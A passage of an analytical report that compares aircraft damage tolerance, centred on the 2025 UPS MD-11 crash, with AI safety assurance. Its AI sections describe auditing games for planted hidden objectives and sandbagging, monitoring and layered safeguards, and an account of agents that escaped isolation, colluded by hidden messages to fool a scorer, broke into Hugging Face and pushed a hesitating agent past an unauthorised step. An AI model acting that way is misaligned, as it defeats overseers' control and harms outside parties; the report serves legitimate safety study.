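The NTSB found ten earlier failures of the same kind of bearing on MD-11s. In the first, in 2002, the race had broken in half and bent the forward lug, leaving a 0.032-inch gap between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing advised the airline to replace the bearing at once and the whole rear fitting at the next heavy maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing put the case through its formal safety review, and the company no longer has its analysis.

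In September 2007 a maintenance company found a broken bearing race and a cracked lug on an MD-11 that had made 6,058 flights. The crack was too large to grind out. This time Boeing's safety review board considered the case. It decided there was no safety issue because a broken bearing would not cause the lug joint to fail, and because calculations showed practically no crack growth in the lug.

Boeing designed a new bearing without the groove and wrote to airlines in 2008 and 2011. In the 2011 letter, it described four failures on three aircraft, told airlines to check whether the race was sticking out of the lugs, and said a failure would not be dangerous in flight. It recommended replacing unserviceable bearings with the new type, but did not rule out fitting another of the old type. Neither letter mentioned damage to a lug, according to Aviation Week. UPS read both and decided it did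 not need to act.

UPS and Boeing disagree about who should have turned this advice into a required inspection. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports that UPS says Boeing added the improved check to its maintenance manual but not to the approved schedule that would have required it. The company that maintained the aircraft said UPS's instructions were to check for corrosion, not for signs of a failed bearing. A UPS engineering director told the hearing that, under the existing programme, the race "would have flown to failure".

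After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 other MD-11s and found the bearing race out of position on three of them (Lee, 2026, *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*). That is 12%, a larger share than the 7% of Boeing 707s found with cracked tailplane spars after Lusaka. An inspector with enough access can see a displaced race, so the existing inspection methods could have found this damage if someone had sent inspectors to look for it on every aircraft.

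The FAA grounded the MD-11 in November 2025 and let it return in May 2026 with new bearings and more frequent inspections. Rose (2026) reports in *NTSB hearing will probe cause of fiery UPS jet crash* that FedEx resumed flying its MD-11s, while UPS retired its own.

The NTSB has not yet decided on a probable cause. At the close of the hearing, Homendy said she hoped to have the final report by May 2027 (NTSB (2026)), and the investigation was still open on the first anniversary of the crash (LEX 18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*). The physical sequence is fairly well established, but the NTSB still has to judge how much each organisation contributed.

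### Mistakes that no test would have exposed

In *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011), an article about the Aloha accident, the sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents happen even when engineers do competent work and follow the rules, because something they had good grounds to believe turns out to be false. He calls these epistemic accidents because they come from the limits of knowledge.

He argues that a test is evidence about an aircraft in service only if it resembles service in every respect that matters. Engineers rely on the same theories the test is supposed to check when they judge which respects matter. They can test that judgement too, but the second test rests on further judgements. At some point they have to trust what they believe, as De Havilland's engineers did when they relied on the Comet nose section.

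Downer distinguishes epistemic accidents from those explained by the better-known theory in Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which attributes some disasters to unexpected interactions in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another. An epistemic accident can happen in something as simple as a sheet of riveted aluminium if engineers are wrong about how it behaves.

As a result, tests cannot demonstrate the reliability that regulators ask for. For systems such as flight controls, regulators expect catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which they take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. Engineers therefore calculate such figures from models, which contain the beliefs in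 question.

Yet airliners are very safe. Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) attributes this mainly to the industry's reluctance to depart from designs that have worked and to what it has learned from past accidents. Manufacturers change designs slowly, so most of a new airliner resembles aircraft that have already flown for millions of hours. When a belief turns out to be wrong, investigators find out why, and the next design incorporates the answer. Downer doubts that industries without this kind of history, such as nuclear power, can claim the same reliability from analysis alone.

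The Comet, a radical design that failed early, supports his view. The Martin 202 fits it less well, because it was a fairly conventional propeller aircraft and lost a wing almost as early. Changing designs slowly makes surprise failures less likely but does not rule them out.

The MD-11 is a harder test of Downer's explanation. It was developed from the DC-10 and had a long service record, and an earlier accident had already drawn attention to the engine mounts. In 1979 American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, lost its left engine and pylon on take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Investigators traced the failure to a cracked flange on the rear mount, which mechanics had damaged when they removed the engine and pylon together. After Louisville, investigators found no earlier damage to the corresponding flange. The industry's 1979 lesson concerned a different part of the mount from the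 one that failed at Louisville.

Slow change can also preserve mistakes. Konopka recalls working on a new version of an older aircraft whose designers had placed two air-data sensors far enough apart that one bird could not hit both. The team was ready to keep the spacing, but she looked up recent bird strikes and found that it was too small for the birds involved. The MD-11's bearing similarly kept the classification it had received when the aircraft was new.

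### Were the warnings clear beforehand?

Many accident investigators would reject the idea that Louisville was unforeseeable. Barry Turner's influential *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) described how warning signs can build up over years while an organisation misreads them or fails to pass them on. Ten broken bearings fit that pattern, as do the reports of corroded and cracked joints before Aloha and the stains on the China Airlines 747. Jeff Guzzetti, who has investigated crashes for both the NTSB and the FAA, told the Associated Press that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company all had some part in what happened, and that "this got missed".

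The difficulty with this view is that investigators work backwards from a crash. They look for earlier reports about the part that failed and usually find some, but they rarely look for similar reports about parts that never caused a crash. The FAA's figures give an idea of how many there are. According to Rosenblatt, Brian Knaup, an FAA manager, told the hearing that Boeing aircraft generate more than 20,000 service difficulty reports a year. The FAA received four about this bearing in 14 years, or about one in 70,000. That would not have prompted a study of the trend, whereas smoke in the cockpit, which airlines report about 100 times a year, would have.

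Reports were also scattered, and no single organisation knew of all ten failures. Boeing heard of seven and the FAA of four. Only two were reported to both, and one, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, was reported to neither.

Given these numbers, the FAA's trend-monitoring system is easier to excuse than Boeing. Boeing also sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year under a formal agreement, and the FAA issues 50 to 100 compulsory orders as a result. Finding a rare danger among that many reports by counting them is close to impossible. But Boeing had treated a broken bearing as harmless on the grounds that it would not lead to failure of the lugs, and on the aircraft in the 2007 case a lug had cracked. That report alone should have been enough to reopen the question.

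Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, said at the hearing that the information about the cracked lug never entered the formal safety process, and that the decision "might very well have been different" if it had. *NTSB hearing reveals prior warnings before fatal UPS MD-11 crash* (STAT Times, 2026) repeats a stronger claim by Clifford Law Offices, which represents seven of the victims' families. The firm says Boeing's own review board concluded in 2007 that a failed bearing could damage the lugs, and that management still did not treat it as a safety issue. Because the firm is suing over the crash, its account needs support from the NTSB's findings.

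None of the earlier failures caused a crash, which was weak evidence of safety but may also have reassured airlines and Boeing. If a broken race led to the loss of the aircraft one time in four, and the cases were independent, the chance of ten in a row ending safely would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Ten safe outcomes therefore barely rule out a one-in-four risk, and Boeing knew of only two cases when its review board decided in 2007.

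So Downer's theory explains the first mistake better than the later ones. Rohr was probably making the kind of reasonable assumption Downer describes when it left the bearing off the list, though a fatigue test of the mount with a broken race could have exposed the error if anyone had thought to run one. After 2007, Boeing had the evidence against that assumption. Service experience had turned up a mistake that analysis missed, as Downer says it does, but the people who received the reports interpreted them to fit the existing analysis.

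Better reporting could therefore have saved the Louisville aircraft. It would have helped the Dan-Air 707 less, because nobody had reason to suspect the 11th fastener hole without a test of the actual tailplane.

### What the accident record can show

Airliner accidents of every kind have become much rarer. Boeing's annual statistical summary of jet accidents shows more than ten per million departures around 1960 and far fewer in recent decades, with loss of control and collisions with terrain among the leading causes of death. Airframe failures account for a small part of the total.

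It is harder to establish how structural failure's share of accidents has changed over time. The standard international accident categories group structural failures with failures of landing gear, flight controls and other equipment outside the engines. An accident can also fit several headings, so any calculated share depends on which one is chosen. The Louisville accident began with fatigue in a part that holds an engine, and the 1985 Japan Airlines 747 crash was a structural failure, a maintenance error and a loss of flight controls.

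The structural share of accidents can also mislead about the trend. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents in 10 million flights in one decade, five of them structural, and five accidents in the same number of flights in a later decade, one of them structural. The structural share rises from 5% to 20%, even though the chance of a structural accident on any flight falls by 80%. Counting deaths instead of accidents changes the comparison again. Two faulty repairs, on the Japan Airlines and China Airlines 747s, led to 745 deaths, while the two Comet accidents that changed the industry killed 56 people.

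The Air Force's record is clearer because Tiffany and colleagues counted structural losses directly. More than half of the 37 losses since 1972 had causes other than fatigue, and a programme aimed only at fatigue cracks would not address those causes. The fatigue losses averaged about one every two and a half years over roughly 38 years.

With numbers that small, a few years without a loss are weak evidence that the rate has fallen. If the underlying rate stayed the same, the Air Force would have about a 12% chance of going five years without a fatigue loss. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only after around a decade without one.

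Neither record separates out the failures that matter most for judging damage tolerance, which are those at unlisted places. A crack that inspectors missed at a listed place calls for better inspection, while a crack at an unlisted place shows that the analysis was incomplete. The Air Force total combines the two. It also leaves out cases where the aircraft survived, including the five races that airlines found broken before Boeing asked for later inspections of the MD-11's lugs.

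## The case for assuming undetected flaws in AI systems

AI developers also meet failures that their checks did not cover. In 2026, OpenAI made limited internal use of a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions before restoring limited access.

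Engineers at least draw an airframe before building it. A model like the one behind ChatGPT instead gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well on a huge set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and engineers cannot yet read them reliably from the numbers, so developers cannot list everything that might go wrong and check each item.

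AI developers could apply damage tolerance without a complete list of possible flaws. A developer would assume that a newly trained model already has a harmful tendency that testing missed, and would have to show that safeguards and repeated checks would catch it before it did serious harm. The Air Force's standard flaw represented a burr, a scratch or a forging lap, and nobody had to know which. One assumed tendency could likewise represent the effects of poor training data, a badly chosen reward or deliberate tampering.

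### Who argues from aircraft to AI

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked for decades on showing that critical computer systems are safe. Their 2024 paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, sets out eight steps that makers of systems such as flight controls follow. The steps start with describing the environment the system will work in, include listing hazards, and end with a documented argument that the system is safe. In civil aircraft, one requirement is that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

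General-purpose AI models fit these steps badly. Engineers do not know in detail how a trained model works, so they cannot check it against a specification. The developer also does not know every product in which other companies will use the model, so it cannot list the hazards.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby describe three strategies. Fault avoidance means building a system without faults, fault tolerance means catching a fault before it causes a failure, and resilience means recovering afterwards. They consider fault avoidance infeasible for AI at present because nobody understands the systems well enough. It depends on a sound model, much as safe-life design depended on sound parts. They recommend relying as little as possible on the model and surrounding it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional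 methods.

They say fault tolerance requires developers to define safe behaviour well enough for a guard to recognise a departure from it. They also warn that resilience does not apply directly where a failure would be irreversible, although the same techniques could help detect near misses.

Others point to aviation's institutions. In *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* (The Straits Times), Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, recommends rigorous testing before deployment and accident investigations that aim to prevent recurrence rather than assign blame. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, has said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's.

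Bloomfield and Rushby take their example from flight controls, and Shahidi takes his from accident investigation. The comparison with cracked airframes that follows is this report's extension of their argument.

| Damage tolerance | Possible equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Assumed flaw | A harmful tendency as frequent as the tests could have missed |
| Probability of detection | The share of deliberately planted flaws that auditors find |
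| Critical crack size | The point beyond which the safeguards could not prevent serious harm |
| Crack growth rate | How quickly a model, or one episode of misbehaviour, reaches that point |
| Inspection interval | The time between checks, short enough to allow several chances |
| Loss of one load path | The failure of any one safeguard |

### How large a flaw to assume

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that n test conversations all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives, for large n,

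p ≈ 3/n

If a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds nothing wrong, the model could still misbehave in three conversations out of every 10,000. At that rate, a million public conversations a day would include 300 harmful ones.

This upper limit is a reasonable choice for the assumed flaw. The Air Force likewise planned around the largest crack that could have survived its cold proof test of the F-111.

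The formula holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. A model may also behave differently when its output shows that it has recognised a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set levels at which further progress is blocked. A careful developer would therefore assume a flaw with a failure rate somewhat above 3/n.

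The presumption of a hidden flaw works like a design load. It sets how strong the safeguards must be, and does not predict that a particular model is dangerous. It can serve that purpose even if, as a sceptic could object, nobody can ever disprove it. KLM's objection to an explicit fail-safe rule applies here too, since any assumed flaw is partly arbitrary, but an arbitrary flaw can still set the strength of the safeguards.

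There is also evidence that flaws are common. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go ahead without the user's permission. The tests caught those flaws but had missed the ones in the long-running model. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment", meaning training that makes a model act as people intend. It therefore relies heavily on security and isolation during research. To that extent, one leading developer already works on the presumption of undetected flaws.

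### Planting flaws and looking for them

The nearest AI equivalent to the inspection trials on cracked specimens is an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find the flaw without knowing what it is.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an early auditing game. The researchers gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting the scoring system that rewards it, then trained it further to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Researchers also cannot repeat such a game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

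Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat the task without remembering it. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta lets others download and modify. The behaviours included constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by two methods and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from admitting it, which produced 56 models.

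The auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses after each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time when its only tool was ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The auditor's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

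These rates are far below the 90% that aircraft engineers look for. The auditor was fairly weak, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better use of the tools would improve its results. But the experiment made the task easier, because the auditor knew there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Flaws planted by narrow extra training may also leave clearer traces than flaws that emerge during a model's main training.

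A detection curve also needs an equivalent of crack size. The obvious candidate is how often the behaviour appears in ordinary use. The auditor reliably found flattery by conversation alone because the model flattered everyone, but it struggled with behaviours that depended on the subject or on who was asking. If researchers planted the same behaviour at several frequencies and plotted the auditor's success rate against frequency, they would have a curve like the ones for cracks.

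### Why auditors should change methods

The results also bear on repeated inspections that miss the same crack. The auditor investigated each behaviour 64 times with each tool, 16 times for each of four models. For two of the behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues compare ordinary conversation with a version in which the auditor could also read reports from Petri, an automated testing program:

| Planted behaviour | Found by conversation alone | Found with Petri's reports |
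|---|---|---|
| Withholds information if animals might be harmed | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |

Across the two behaviours, conversation alone found the flaw 60% of the time. Three investigations by conversation alone would miss about one flaw in five, nearly all of them cases of models agreeing with mistaken users. If every investigation had the same 60% chance, three would miss only about one in 16, but the chance was very different for the two behaviours. Replacing the third investigation with one that uses Petri's reports would cut the misses to about one in ten. Petri's reports did slightly worse overall, at 30.9% against 35.5%, but are worth having because they help find different flaws.

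The effect is clearer for one behaviour, a scepticism of AI regulation that some models showed only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one group, conversation alone revealed this in 1 of 16 investigations, while two of the other tools revealed it in 15 of 16.

### False alarms

Sheshadri and colleagues planted a flaw in every model, so their experiment could not show how often auditors wrongly report a flaw in a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models. A model sandbags when it scores below its ability on a test, which could lead a developer to underestimate how dangerous it is. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. The team also gave models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to distract the auditors.

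A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to decide which of five models were sandbagging. It classified one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging the three models that were not sandbagging. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

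Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models from one game are too few to give a detection rate. To meet the standard NASA sets for its suppliers' inspectors, auditors would need to find the flaw in 29 out of 29 models. The game was also hard by design, because its first team was trying to win. It represents a dishonest developer better than one whose model has gone wrong by accident.

The second phase was more encouraging. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance every time. This sometimes improved sound models too, so it was a poor way to tell them apart. But a developer could apply it to every model without knowing which ones need it, as the Air Force did when it replaced the centre wings of its early C-130s. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure, but caution that it may not work as well on models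 that underperform for other reasons.

Developers already run simpler audits before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits that use 16 scenarios to test for four kinds of behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. One reported misbehaviour rate came entirely from a single scenario. If a flaw appears in one kind of situation out of six, there is about a 5% chance that 16 randomly chosen situations would all miss it. The developers do not treat the audits as proof of how the model would behave in use, and read the scores alongside evidence from live deployment.

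### When a flaw becomes critical

In a metal sheet, the critical crack size falls as stress rises. Similarly, the more capable an AI model is, the smaller the flaw its safeguards can tolerate. A tendency to cheat on tests is a nuisance in a weak model but dangerous in one that can break into another company's computers.

Developers have tried to use capability thresholds to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines levels of ability at which the risk of severe harm rises meaningfully. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company writes one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on whether its safeguards are strong enough. An internal group then judges the remaining risk. By August 2026 OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls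 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

These thresholds describe the load on the safeguards but not the safeguards' strength, and critical size depends on both. In August 2026 a post on the Alignment Forum, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, complained that no company had published criteria for an adequate safeguard. It called on companies to publish them before deciding whether a model meets them.

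In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set threshold. The criteria at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI's reason, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), is that monitoring becomes harder as models improve.

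The proposal bases its thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories can hardly compare their figures. An airline and a manufacturer, by contrast, can agree on the length of a crack.

### How fast a flaw grows, and how often to check

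An episode of AI misbehaviour can become critical within days. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the record through an improved monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

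Those 30 hours correspond to the time a crack takes to grow from detectable to critical. An aircraft engineer who wanted three chances to find the crack would check every ten hours. OpenAI aims to move much faster, raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. The whole process would use at most about one of the 30 hours.

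The replay favours the improved system, because OpenAI built it after learning how the attack had gone. Similarly, after the Lusaka crash, inspectors who knew where to look could find cracks that others would have missed. A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

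Checking this often is expensive. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. An engineer would also want the growth rate from the fastest plausible episode, and one well-documented attack is not enough to establish it.

A model's abilities and tendencies also change over months, through further training or new connections to other software. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that companies typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under European rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report sooner if further training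 changes the model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. This requirement resembles the rule that operators must reassess a fuselage after a repair.

A calendar interval shares a weakness with Aloha's maintenance programme, which counted flight hours although the cracks grew with each flight. Suppose checks happen every six months and the relevant ability doubles in that time. If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months, the ability grows eightfold between checks. OpenAI's original 2023 framework avoided this by requiring new evaluations at every doubling of effective computing power, as quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*. Tying checks to growth is closer to aircraft practice, and it can be combined with a maximum of six months between checks.

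### Losing one safeguard

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the company or national frameworks they had examined mentioned defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection. The frameworks relied on testing the model and adjusting it, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. Their complaint is now partly out of date. OpenAI has organised its protections into four layers and says that if one fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

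Arithmetic shows why layered safeguards are attractive. The flaw assumed earlier produces 300 harmful attempts a day. Suppose three safeguards stand in the way: limits on what the model can reach, a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, and a review of results before anyone uses them. Each stops 99 attempts in 100, and their failures are unrelated.

| Safeguards working | Harmful attempts that get through |
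|---|---|
| Three | One in about nine years |
| Two | One in about a month |
| One | Three a day |

Developers can also test several layers with fewer trials than one very strong safeguard. Showing with 95% confidence that a safeguard lets through fewer than 1 attempt in 100 takes about 300 trials without a miss, or 900 for three such safeguards. Showing that a single safeguard lets through fewer than one in a million would take about three million.

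The table also shows why staff must notice a failed safeguard quickly. The chance that something gets through before they notice is about 3% if they find the failure within a day, and about 95% if it goes unnoticed for 100 days. The Boeing 707 at Lusaka also had a spare chord, and it made up to 100 flights after the main chord broke.

OpenAI followed this logic after the July attack, when its isolation failed. It paused research work in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and it assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It now has teams of its strongest models try to escape the new environment. Boeing's engineers did something similar when they dropped a blade through a pressurised fuselage. The closest equivalent to Boeing's test would be to switch off each safeguard in turn and check whether the others hold.

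This depends on the safeguards failing independently. The two lugs on the MD-11's engine mount did not fail independently, because one broken bearing overloaded both. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for diversity, meaning safeguards that work in different ways, with the simplest on the outside.

### Safety cases

A developer could set out these assumptions and figures for others to check in a safety case, which aviation and nuclear power already use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed adopting them and describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In October 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, on models that hide their abilities and goals. Britain's AI Security Institute has also planned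 to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than today's, with a focus on loss of control.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level and make aviation's rigour hard to match. By November it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

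In the September guidelines, alignment training and cleaner training data are meant to prevent flaws, much as good quality control protects a safe-life part. Isolation, monitoring and automatic pauses are meant to work even if a flaw is present. A damage-tolerant safety case would rest mainly on the second group. It would state the size of the assumed flaw, the measured detection rate and the time available, with evidence for each. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for a model in public use.

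Safety engineers have criticised how AI developers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases using experience from other safety-critical industries. Bloomfield and Rushby say that accidents to modern aircraft come from missed hazards and poor safety requirements, never from failing to build to specification. This is too sweeping for airframes, since a bad repair destroyed the China Airlines 747, but it fits the Louisville crash, where nobody had listed the bearing as critical.

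The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which ask developers to list the remaining risks. A list can leave out the risk that matters. OpenAI's 2023 framework included an ongoing search for "unknown-unknowns", but a search cannot prove that nothing was missed. Assuming a flaw helps because developers can design safeguards without knowing its cause, although the safeguards must still detect its effects.

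Mowshowitz thinks even the full set of guidelines would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also proposes that companies count an attempt at harmful action as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Under a similar rule, the cracked lug that a maintenance company found on an MD-11 in 2007 would have counted as an incident, although the engine was still attached.

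## Where AI systems differ from airframes

Airlines can keep flying aircraft that may have cracks because engineers have measured how fast cracks grow, a crack does not change when someone inspects it, and most airliners resemble earlier ones with millions of flights behind them. AI models are much less predictable in all three respects. They also run as thousands of identical copies, which may all go wrong in the same way.

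### Cracks follow a growth law

The Paris law lets engineers estimate how long a crack will take to become critical. AI developers have similar laws for ability. A language model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), data and computing power. But Canale (2026) writes in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that "no comparable law exists for alignment".

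In published results, some faults become more common as models get larger and others become less common. Canale's survey finds that larger models tend to be more sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too readily, but better at judging how likely their answers are to be right. In one family of models that process images, going from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters cut a fault called language shortcuts from 27.5% to 4.7% but raised visual sycophancy from 72.4% to 95.3%.

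Canale proposes a separate law for each kind of bad behaviour:

B = aN^α

N is the size of the model, and B is the effort needed to bring the behaviour down to a fixed rate. The constants a and α come from experiments. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale estimated α from published data on one family of small models and from new tests on another:

| Behaviour to correct | Models | α |
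|---|---|---|
| Giving in to attacks designed to fool a classifier | Pythia | 0.60 |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | −0.05 |
| Risky stated attitudes | Same | 0.48 |
| Sycophancy | Same | 0.89, too uncertain to classify |

With an exponent of 0.60, a model ten times as large takes about four times the effort to correct, and with 0.89 it takes nearly eight times. Canale also planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in the Qwen models. When the trainer knew the trigger, 256 or fewer training examples were enough to remove it, but it survived general safety training at four of the five model sizes.

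This is a preprint by one author, who makes no claim about the most advanced models. The law also relates effort to size and does not describe how a tendency grows over time, so nobody could use it to set an inspection interval.

Canale shows mathematically that results from small models can mislead too. Suppose the total effort of correcting a model of size N is the sum of two power laws, 10N^0.5 and 0.1N^1.2. The total grows roughly as N^0.5 around N = 1 and as N^0.64 around N = 100. By N = 10,000 it grows as N^1.1, faster than the model. A researcher who stopped at 100 would wrongly expect correction to keep taking less effort relative to model size. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a sharper break. Below a certain size, models that reason better are less truthful, and above it reasoning and truthfulness improve together. That size depends on the training data and the model's design,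 whereas the constants for an aluminium alloy stay much the same from one aircraft to the next.

Current models also vary widely in how often they game a test instead of doing the task. The testing company Gray Swan measured rates from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. How a developer trains a model evidently matters a great deal, and a law based on size alone would not account for it.

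There is some evidence that misbehavior can grow during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) looks back at a training run that contributed to the main model behind the July attack. Complex cheating and forbidden communication between agents became more common as the run went on, and the training reinforced some of the cheating. But OpenAI plotted these trends after the attack, using a monitor it had improved with hindsight, and one run does not provide the constants needed to predict growth in the next.

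The best reply is that aviation also began without its theory. In the mid-1950s American designers still relied on strength tests and margins, and Boeing was cutting open pressurised fuselages before Paris proposed his law of crack growth. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the approach much further back, to early builders who noted failures, developed good practice and tried to make things strong enough. AI developers could also begin with tests and margins. For example, they could test a model on tasks one and a half times as long as the longest they allow users to set, much as an airframe has to carry one and a half times its limit load.

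This is a reasonable way to start, but the aviation record shows its weakness. The Comet and the B-47 both passed their strength tests, then failed from fatigue, which those tests did not measure. Similarly, a margin on task length would not protect against a failure that depends on something else, such as whether the system can reach other agents.

Monitoring is a better way to make up for the lack of an AI equivalent to the crack-growth law. Engineers need to know how fast cracks grow because they cannot inspect an aircraft on every flight, but a developer can check every action a model takes. These checks protect a run in progress as long as the monitor works, but they do not help a developer decide today how strong the safeguards for next year's model should be.

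Developers could test whether a usable law exists by recording the rate of each bad behaviour at fixed points in several training runs, fitting a curve to the early rates, and publishing a prediction before measuring the later ones. METR wants outside researchers to be able to gather related evidence by removing parts of the training data and seeing how the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

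### Copies share their flaws

Copies of an AI model are identical, whereas two aircraft built to the same drawings have different scratches and slightly different holes. The F-111 fitting that broke was unlike the one in the fatigue test, but a developer who tests one copy of a model has tested them all, and can correct them all at once. However, copies facing the same situation are likely to go wrong in the same way, much as neighbouring rivet holes crack at about the same age.

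The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case so far. To measure the hacking skills of several models, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 discovered a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 later took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, so they could fool it.

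Many of these agents were under the same pressure. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 22% of tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. METR notes that some of them were impossible because of unintended faults in the tasks.

The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which agents one counts. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the message board, but only a few per cent of all those OpenAI launched. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. The figure for these 533 agents is the most informative, because agents that never found the board could not join. It means that a copy in that situation usually did what the others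 did.

Shared flaws are only part of the explanation, because the agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. This is similar to how a structural member overloads its neighbours when it breaks. We cannot tell from METR's counts how many agents would have attacked without the messages.

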